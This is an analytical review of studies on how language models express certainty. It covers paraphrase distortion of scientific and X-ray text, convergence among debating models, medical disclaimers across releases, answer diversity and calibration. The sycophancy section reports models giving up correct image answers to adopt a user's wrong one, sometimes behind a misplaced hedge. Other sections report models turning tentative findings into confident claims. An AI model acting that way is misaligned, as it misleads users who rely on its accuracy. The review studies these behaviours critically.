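The sources were 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained an epistemic marker. Five models paraphrased every source, rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times*, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients.

| | Findings distorted: paraphrase | Findings distorted: news | X-ray sentences distorted: paraphrase | X-ray sentences distorted: simplified | Rises per fall: findings | Rises per fall: X-rays |
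|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both kinds of text. GPT-5.4 nano did so only on X-ray sentences, and Llama did so on neither kind.

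A ratio above 1 could mean that the sources contained many hedges, since a hedged sentence has more room to become certain. Belem and colleagues therefore compared equal-sized groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sources. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the tentative sentences, but the models lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. A model that only pulled every text towards a moderate tone would have changed both groups about equally often.

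Journalistic conventions explain part of the effect in the news task, where Claude and Gemini often wrote that scientists had "discovered" something. But the same judge found distortion in only 23.9% of the news texts that people had written about these findings. The comparison is loose because journalists may have had other information about the research.

Larger models didn't always do better, and some lowered certainty more often than they raised it. In the news task, Claude Haiku 4.5 distorted 74.8% of texts and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 55.7%, but GPT-5.4 distorted 46.1%, about as many as GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in just 15.1% of the texts, so it must have lowered it in 31.0%. On X-ray paraphrases, the same model distorted 19.0% of texts, mostly by raising certainty (16.2%). Whether a model tends to raise or lower certainty therefore depends on the task as well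 as the model.

When the researchers set the sampling temperature to 0, so that the models always chose the most likely token, distortion increased in every model, mostly because of additional rises in expressed certainty. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain the distortion. Lowering the temperature also makes repeated answers more alike, so a single setting can reduce response diversity and raise expressed certainty without changing the model's knowledge.

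Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases of findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% in news. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so average certainty would look almost unchanged, although the judge still found a shift in about 40% of the texts.

### Five paraphrases in a row

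Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own paraphrase, up to five times, and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the distortion of scientific findings appeared in the first paraphrase, while distortion of X-ray sentences accumulated with each round. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of sentences with raised certainty grew by 13 to 20 percentage points after the first paraphrase, while the share with lowered certainty stayed flat.

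The growth is slower than one might expect from the first step. If every paraphrase had a 20% chance of inflating any sentence not yet inflated, the share after five would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

If inflated sentences stayed inflated, the chance of inflation must have dropped to about 7% per paraphrase after the first for the total to reach only 40%. Some sentences evidently lose their hedges at once, while others keep them for several rounds.

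The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 epistemic markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. A sentence with several hedges can lose them one at a time, which could explain the slow accumulation, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't have people paraphrase the same sentences five times, so we can't tell whether they would preserve the hedges any better.

### Lost hedges and a model's own claims

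Belem and colleagues tested whether models drop hedges because they believe the claims. They asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific finding and compared the replies with the changes in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to suggest that belief drives the changes. So when a model turns "may" into "is", we can't conclude that it was already sure of the claim or has become surer.

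How well a model preserves hedges when rewriting text doesn't show whether it is overconfident when it answers questions itself. A model could copy every "may" correctly and still state its own mistakes as facts. Its own claims have no source sentence that sets the right level of certainty, so judging them still requires correct answers or an estimate of the model's internal confidence.

Rewriting can worsen the calibration of someone else's text. The invented model A gave 300 wrong answers in 1,000. It hedged 200 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. If a second model shortens these answers and drops 40% of the hedges, regardless of which answers are right, the share of wrong answers without a hedge rises from 33% to 60%, and the AUROC of the hedges falls from 0.76 to 0.66. A reader of the shortened answers would blame model A for overconfidence that the second model added.

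### Growing certainty in a group of models

A change in hedging is harder to interpret in a conversation than in a rewrite, because there is no source text to set the right level of certainty. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models agreed on a short thematic label for an online comment. Each model proposed a label, revised it over one to five rounds using one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns, and then gave a final version.

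To track confidence, the researchers used a list of 65 expressions of certainty and another of 70 hedges:

$$\text{Conf} = \frac{\text{certainty expressions} - \text{hedges}}{\text{tokens}}.$$

"This label might capture the main theme" has seven words, including one hedge, so it scores −0.14 if each word is one token. Replacing "might" with "clearly" changes the score to +0.14. "I agree with the others" scores 0, so a model can raise its average by moving from tentative proposals to plain agreement, without using any words that express certainty.

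All the models' scores rose over the rounds, and their labels became more alike. DeepSeek-R1 hedged most, but the researchers had left in its reasoning traces, which tend to be hesitant anyway.

Parfenova and colleagues had no correct labels, so they could not measure whether accuracy rose too. They had chosen the comments because human annotators disagreed on them, and a comment can have several reasonable themes. In one discussion, the five models began with five different labels, including "Misguided Compassion" and "Criticizing Enabling Culture", and all ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". The researchers considered this a loss of nuance. In another, the models settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", which kept the meaning of their first proposals.

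Agreement among the models is weak evidence that a label is good, because the models read one another's suggestions. Their labels therefore aren't independent, unlike answers from repeated sampling. If four models copy the fifth, the five matching labels contain no more information than one.

The models chose increasingly similar words for their labels, but their discussions as a whole did not become more repetitive. With the prompt that produced the most agreement, lexical diversity stayed flat or rose slightly over the rounds.

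### Similar texts with different opinions

Ordinary debates show even more clearly that similar texts can express different views. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, which left mostly differences in style and framing.

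When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies ended up in a characteristic region, separate from those of the other models. When two different models debated, they usually moved closer together. The researchers measured this as

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between final replies when A debates B}}{\text{distance between final replies when each debates itself}}.$$

$C$ is the percentage by which the distance between two partners' styles shrinks, so a fall from 10 to 7.6 gives a $C$ of 24%. The average over 17 pairs was close to this. $C$ was 68% for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano, and slightly negative for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini Flash, whose styles moved slightly further apart. Partners often became more alike, but most kept much of their own style.

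After every turn, each model also filled in a questionnaire about its position on the topic. As the Gemini and GPT models' replies grew more similar, their positions became milder. Grok's replies as supporter and opponent also grew more similar, but its positions stayed far apart. Someone who measured only how similar the replies were would have wrongly concluded that the two sides were moving toward agreement.

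Forceful wording also occurred alongside agreement. On scales from 0 to 1, an LLM judge gave Nemotron's debates with itself 0.84 for intensity and 0.84 for agreement, but only 0.03 for rebuttal. The debate topics have no correct answers against which to judge whether the forceful wording was overconfident.

A model's vocabulary can shrink during a conversation. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's 2025 report that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with an extremely reduced vocabulary. This happened without further training, so a narrower vocabulary late in a conversation may reflect only what the model has just read and written.

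### Hedging while giving way to a user

More hedging isn't necessarily a sign of better calibration. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. They asked five models questions about images, such as the time on a clock or whether a pathology slide showed a certain feature, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure. A user then gave a wrong answer, either along with the question or after the model replied.

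Averaged over five ways of applying pressure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 40% of the time when the answer came with the question and 51% when it came afterwards. Grok 4.2's rate fell from 37% when the wrong answer came with the question to 11% when it came afterwards.

An LLM panel also identified where in the reasoning each model began to give in to the user, for example when it reread the image, acknowledged the user's opinion or expressed doubt about its own conclusion. Only the last is hedging in the usual sense. For all five models, giving in began more often with expressed doubt when the user objected after the first answer.

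This finding is tentative. The panel and the human annotators agreed well on whether a model had given way (kappa of 0.83 to 0.93) but only weakly on where it started (0.28 to 0.48). The annotators agreed no better with one another on that point (0.35 to 0.46). The set-up may also contribute to the increase, because a model is unlikely to write "I may have been wrong" before it has answered.

Islam and colleagues also searched the reasoning for sentences similar to any of 57 phrases. They call all 57 hedges, but only 12 express doubt about an earlier answer. Others include "you are right" and "looking at the image again". One model gave in with almost none of this language, so even the broad list would have missed most of the times it did so.

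When a model hedges while giving in to a user, the hedge can apply to the wrong claim. Suppose a model correctly reads a clock as 7:15, the user insists on 3:35, and the model replies, "I may have misread the hands. It is 3:35." A hedge counter would score this as a wrong answer that the model flagged as uncertain. But the hedge applies to 7:15, the correct time, and the model states 3:35 as fact. Researchers can avoid this mistake by scoring each claim separately, or by comparing the model's certainty about the same claim before and after the user objects.

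### Changed behaviour in unchanged phrasing

Models can also change what they do while their wording stays almost the same. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had groups of five coding agents share one computer to run their programs. Before each turn, the agents bid credits, exchanged messages and voted on the order. This continued for up to four programming tasks, with reports and memories carried over between them.

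When agents could revise their bids, they made or cited rules of their own in 33% of cases during the first task and 73% during the third. When bids were fixed, the figure fell from 48% to 37%. Among agents running GLM-5.3, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits over a run.

Kumar and colleagues compared the words and three-word sequences in the agents' private reasoning over time and found that similarity stayed high and steady. This is not very surprising, because the agents faced the same kind of decision repeatedly. "My bid is 100 credits for position 1" and "My bid is 400 credits for position 1" share seven of their eight words, so a fourfold increase in the bid barely affects a measure of word overlap.

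Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 gradually used more words about rules and commitments, which fits their behaviour. The share of new vocabulary also fell from about 50% to 12%, but this share, like the type-token ratio, tends to fall as a text gets longer, even if the writing stays just as varied.

The agents' bids may reveal expectations that their phrasing doesn't. In the first task, GLM-5.3 agents close to their deadline bid an average of 101 credits, while agents with more time bid 46. In the third task, those close to their deadline bid 70 and the others bid 225. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to recognise when too little time remained to finish. If so, the bids reflected a change in how likely the agents thought they were to succeed. But the evidence is weak, because the two groups bid almost the same in the fourth task, 219 and 236 credits, and nobody compared the agents'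 expectations with their actual chances of finishing.

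## Comparisons across model releases

Comparisons between releases show whether the models people use have changed, but they can't isolate a cause as training experiments can. Researchers have compared disclaimers, grammar, one-word answers and factual claims in older and newer models, and the trends are mixed.

### Medical disclaimers from 2022 to 2025

The steepest decline is in medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025. They took the questions from popular web searches, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results, and asked each model every question three times. They also showed 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images to models that accept images,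 with prompts such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

The researchers defined a disclaimer as an explicit statement that the model isn't a medical professional and that its answer can't replace professional advice. They did not count advice to see a doctor. They used a program to search for variations of "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and also reviewed answers by hand.

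| Release year | Models | Answers to questions with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

A straight line through these four averages falls by 8.1 percentage points a year. But the 2022 figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and because the researchers ran every test in early 2025, it describes the version OpenAI was serving then. The 2024 average depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the nine 2024 models count equally, as the published rates for 2023 and 2025 imply, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most of the decline had happened by 2024.

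The decline also appears within each company's models, so it isn't just the result of testing different companies in different years. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and 0% for GPT-4.5. Gemini Flash fell from 57.2% in version 1.5 to 2.1% in version 2.0, and xAI's Grok from 6% to 0%. Anthropic's Claude models started at 7.3% and ended at 1.8%.

The result for images is less certain. Sharma and colleagues report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the published rates gives about 10.4% for all four 2025 models and 20.0% for 2023, which is close to the reported 2023 figure. Disclaimers on images therefore seem to have roughly halved.

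More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers on images, with a correlation of −0.64 across models. The correlation was −0.70 for mammograms, but weaker and not statistically significant for X-rays and skin images. Developers may have dropped disclaimers because their models had improved, or the two changes may have had separate causes. A correlation between models can't show whether any one model put its disclaimers on its wrong answers. The study reports no accuracy for the 500 written questions, and it leaves the link between missing disclaimers and overconfidence to future research.

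### Disclaimers, referrals and doubt

A disclaimer is a statement about the speaker, while a hedge weakens a particular claim. Medical answers often contain a third kind of cautious language, a referral to a doctor.

| Invented answer | What it expresses | A disclaimer in the 2025 study? |
|---|---|---|
| "This is probably eczema." | Doubt about the diagnosis | No |
| "I'm an AI, not a doctor. This is eczema." | A limit on the speaker's role | Yes |
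| "This is eczema. See a doctor if it spreads." | Advice about what to do next | No |

A disclaimer on every medical answer doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong, and neither does "I think" at the start of every answer. If the model drops the disclaimer, readers lose no information about which answers are wrong, although they may come to trust all the answers more. A disclaimer could help them identify errors only if the model added it more often to wrong answers.

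The models used disclaimers selectively, apparently according to the subject and the stakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of those on medication. GPT-4 Turbo included one for 34% of all mammograms and 52% of those in the category with the most suspicious features. Such features make cancer more likely but don't necessarily make the image harder to interpret.

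A later study that counted referrals seems at first to contradict the decline. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 to 227 messages in which patients described undiagnosed symptoms. GPT-4o then rated the 908 answers on a five-point scale:

1. no disclaimer or referral
2. a general disclaimer
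3. advice to see a doctor if symptoms persist or get worse
4. advice to see a doctor
5. advice to see a doctor urgently

About 97% of the answers recommended a medical professional in some way. For Grok 3, 89% were in the top two categories, although Sharma and colleagues had found no disclaimers in its answers.

Both results can be true, because only one study counts "see a doctor". The questions also differ, and a person with unexplained symptoms needs a referral more often than someone looking up a drug interaction. Reis recorded only the highest category in each answer, so an answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counts as a referral. This means the study can't show how common disclaimers were.

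Referrals depended on urgency. Low-urgency messages made up 34% of all messages but received only 15 of the 213 answers that urged immediate care. A referral doesn't imply doubt, since a model that is certain a patient has appendicitis should send that patient to hospital. The study didn't check whether the medical advice was right, so, like the disclaimer study, it can't show whether the models were overconfident.

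### Two generations of news writing

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared opening paragraphs from *The New York Times* with versions written by two generations of models. The older models were Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B and four sizes of LLaMA. The newer ones were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5. Each model received an article's headline and the first three words of its opening paragraph. The human paragraphs were from October 2023 to January 2024 and from February to May 2025.

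The researchers analysed the texts with the English Resource Grammar, a hand-built computer grammar. It gives every word a detailed grammatical type, such as "verb with one object", and identifies the constructions that join words into sentences. "Lexical diversity" in this study therefore means variety in these grammatical types. A text with fifty different animal names could score the same as one that used "dog" fifty times, although its type-token ratio would be much higher.

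They summarised the variety with two indices from ecology. The Shannon index, $H'$, is the same calculation as semantic entropy, applied to grammatical types. The Simpson index is

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of words or constructions that belong to type $i$. It is the chance that two randomly drawn items have different types. If three types have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, $H'$ is 1.03 and $D$ is 0.62. If the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the indices fall to 0.64 and 0.34.

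The Simpson index is much less sensitive to rare types than the Shannon index. If a writer replaces one type that makes up 2% of a text with twenty types that make up 0.1% each, the Shannon index rises by 0.06 and the Simpson index by only 0.0004.

The human paragraphs hardly changed between the two periods. Their constructions were more varied than those of any model, and the newer models' constructions were less varied than the older models'. The older models used a wider variety of word types than the journalists, but this variety fell particularly sharply in the newer models. The newer models also used a narrower range of punctuation.

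The comparison doesn't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its post-training, however. All the older models were base models, and all the newer ones had been trained to follow instructions. The base models were also given text to continue, while the newer models were told to write one paragraph of two or three sentences as professional journalists. Even the two Mistral models, which have the same number of parameters, differ in both post-training and prompt. A fairer test would include the base versions of the newer models.

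Some of the older models' variety may also not have been an advantage. The word types that most distinguished them included "I", "you" and "we", which suggests a conversational style. But the newer models' sentence lengths were less like journalists'. Sentences of up to 15 tokens made up about a third of the human text and 35% to 39% of the older models' text, but 1% to 4% of the newer models' text.

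Gude and colleagues found that newer models avoided names, dates and measurements, and attributed this to greater care about factual errors. If they are right, narrower language can be a sign of caution. "Officials raised concerns" is less likely to be false than "Mayor Ruiz warned on Tuesday", though neither contains a hedge. A model could become more cautious without any change in its hedging rate. But the researchers didn't check the models' paragraphs for errors, and the models may have been vague because the prompt asked for a short, generic news paragraph.

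### How the One-Word Census scores a model

Parikh avoided one of these problems by using the same prompts for every model. The One-Word Census, which found the largest narrowing at supervised fine-tuning, also compares 105 finished models. Each model answered each of 96 prompts eight times without a system prompt. One prompt was "Name a tree. Reply with one word only."

The score measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with those of all the other models. For an answer $a$, the surprisal is

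$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a)+1}{N+V},$$

where $\text{count}(a)$ is how often the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the number of answers they gave to the prompt, and $V$ is the number of different answers given by anyone. The added 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 names of trees, of which 790 were "oak", 30 "maple" and 12 "pine". A model that says "oak" eight times scores only 0.08 bits. Another says "oak" six times, "maple" once and "ginkgo" once, so there are now four different answers:

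| Answer | Calculation | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | $-\log_2(791/836)$ | 0.08 |
| Maple | $-\log_2(31/836)$ | 4.75 |
| Ginkgo | $-\log_2(1/836)$ | 9.71 |

The second model's average is 1.87 bits. The scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model.

Surprisal compares a model's answers with those of other models, so it can differ from response diversity. A model that said "ginkgo" all eight times would have a very high surprisal and no response diversity. In practice the two were strongly correlated (0.85), because a model that samples more widely gives unusual answers more often.

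### How a changing mix of models creates a trend

Newer models appear to give more conventional answers. Parikh ranked the releases of six families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek) and compared each model with its family's average, so that differences between companies couldn't create a trend. Across the 58 models, later releases tended to have lower surprisal (rank correlation −0.27, p = 0.042).

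Companies sell models in tiers, from small and cheap to large and expensive, and the mix they release changes over time. Suppose a company's small models always score 2.0 bits and its large ones 1.2. In one year it releases three small models and one large one, which average 1.8. The next year it releases one small model and three large ones, and the average falls to 1.4. A chart of yearly averages would show a decline, although neither kind of model had changed.

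When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42), so no trend across the whole panel remained. Claude's scores show how much depends on which models one compares:

| Tier | Surprisal in bits, by version |
|---|---|
| Haiku | 2.29 (3), 1.54 (4.5) |
| Sonnet | 1.35 (4.5), 1.44 (4.6), 1.19 (5), 1.98 (5.5) |
| Opus | 1.32 (4.1), 1.00 (4.5), 1.14 (4.6), 1.12 (4.7), 1.21 (4.8), 1.67 (5), 1.35 (5.5) |
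| Fable | 1.76 (5), 1.30 (5.1) |

Surprisal falls by 1.29 bits from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.5, then rises by 0.98 bits from Opus 4.5 to Sonnet 5.5. Both comparisons mix tiers, and the three tiers of version 4.5 differ by up to 0.54 bits. Claude 3 Haiku also answered only 31 of the 96 prompts. Within the Opus tier, both generation 5 models have higher surprisal than every version from 4.5 to 4.8.

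Although there was no overall trend, surprisal declined within tiers in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, and Claude's rise partly offset these declines. Without Claude, the tier-controlled correlation is −0.40 (p = 0.014). Parikh treats that figure as exploratory because Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing its results.

A change in default settings can also look like a change in the model. Parikh retested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. Their average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, so a company could make its models' answers more conventional by turning reasoning on by default. Researchers also can't always hold the sampling temperature constant. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models kept varying their answers as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

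### Creative answers and factual claims

Two other studies of releases reach opposite conclusions about diversity. In one of them, *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gave models from three years of releases open-ended user queries and the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for an object. Using embeddings, they found a statistically significant decline in diversity, though they call their analysis preliminary. Their similarity scores need the same kind of baseline as those in *Artificial Hivemind*.

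Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured the variety of factual claims instead. They split each answer into claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity, the same effective number that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors about time. The diversity of claims generally increased over time, and smaller models produced more diverse claims than larger ones. All 27 models still produced less diverse claims than a web search, as Parikh notes in a summary of the work.

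These results don't necessarily conflict. A model could include more facts in its answers to factual questions while its creative answers became more predictable. Because of the effect of size, the average diversity of claims can also rise when a company releases more small models, even if no model has improved.

More varied claims aren't necessarily better calibrated. Suppose one model makes five claims about a town, covering its founding, population, river, industry and mayor, while another gives five different founding years. Both have an effective number of 5 if the claims are equally common, but the first model could be right every time and the second at most once in five. We would have to check the claims to tell whether greater variety reflects broader knowledge or more invention.

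Newer models do not necessarily know more obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 100 open-weight models with known release dates, factual recall rose steadily with size but showed no detectable trend over time. If a newer model hedges less on such facts than an older one of the same size, better knowledge is therefore a doubtful explanation. On many reasoning tasks, however, smaller models have caught up with much larger predecessors.

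### Restraint and calibration in the same releases

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* comes closest to a direct test. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) measured both cautious wording and calibration in older and newer models. They wrote 3,000 questions that models should find hard or impossible to answer, with equal numbers about invented people and things, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and values that the researchers had removed from a document.

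A program classified each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, or an unhedged answer that was right or wrong. In a separate turn, the model gave its confidence as a number. From these, the researchers computed three scores:

- Restraint is the share of questions on which the model abstained or hedged.
- Avoidance of false assertions is 1 minus the share of questions with an unhedged wrong answer.
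- Calibration is 1 minus the ECE of the stated numbers, using only unhedged answers.

The overall score gives these weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models, and all four newer models in the paired comparisons scored higher than their predecessors, by 0.052 on average. The published scores match these four pairs:

| Older → newer | Restraint | Avoids false assertions | Calibration | Overall |
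|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.63 | 0.31 → 0.41 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet → Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.87 → 0.84 | 0.60 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| LLaMA 3 70B → LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.54 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.51 |

The p-value for the overall improvement is 0.125, the lowest possible with four pairs. If release order made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to rise or fall, so all 16 possible patterns would be equally likely. All four pairs move in the same direction in two of those patterns, which gives 2/16, or 0.125. Six pairs all moving in the same direction would have given a p-value below 0.05.

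Calibration improved in every pair, but restraint rose clearly in only one. In the GPT pair, restraint barely changed while the ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.37. About 10% of the older model's unhedged answers and about 12% of the newer one's were right. If both models were overconfident throughout, average stated confidence must have fallen from about 80% to 49%. Abstention and hedging rates alone would not have shown this change.

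The Sonnet pair is a more direct counterexample to the idea that less hedging means worse calibration. Restraint fell by 8.5 percentage points, but the ECE improved from 0.40 to 0.14. However, the newer model also gave unhedged wrong answers to 16.0% of the questions, up from 12.6%. Whether it became more overconfident depends on what the user sees. Its numerical confidence estimates are a much better guide to its accuracy, but a user who reads only the answers will see more errors stated as fact.

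Across all 14 models, the correlation between restraint and calibration was 0.33, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.67. The data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

The weakest part of the evidence is how the program classified wording. It agreed only moderately with human coders on the four kinds of reply in 560 answers (kappa = 0.41), and it recognised hedges especially poorly. It was better at separating restraint from unhedged answers (kappa = 0.67), but still underestimated restraint by about 14 percentage points on average. This error is larger than the fall in the Sonnet pair, so some of that fall could reflect a change in phrasing that the program missed.

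The calibration scores depend partly on which questions each model answered. When Şenol and colleagues gave each type of question equal weight, Claude 5 Sonnet dropped from first place overall to fourth. Newer models may also have an advantage on the questions about recent events, because their training data end closer to those events.

No study discussed here has tracked hedging or response diversity together with calibration over a long series of releases. Şenol and colleagues come closest, but they combine hedges with abstentions and don't measure response diversity. They planned to compare eight pairs of older and newer models but lost four because DeepSeek-V3 was no longer available from its provider, GPT-5.5 didn't return answers reliably enough, and reasoning couldn't be turned off in the newer models of two Gemini pairs. Since companies withdraw old models, researchers will have to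 collect answers and confidence scores from each release while it is still available.
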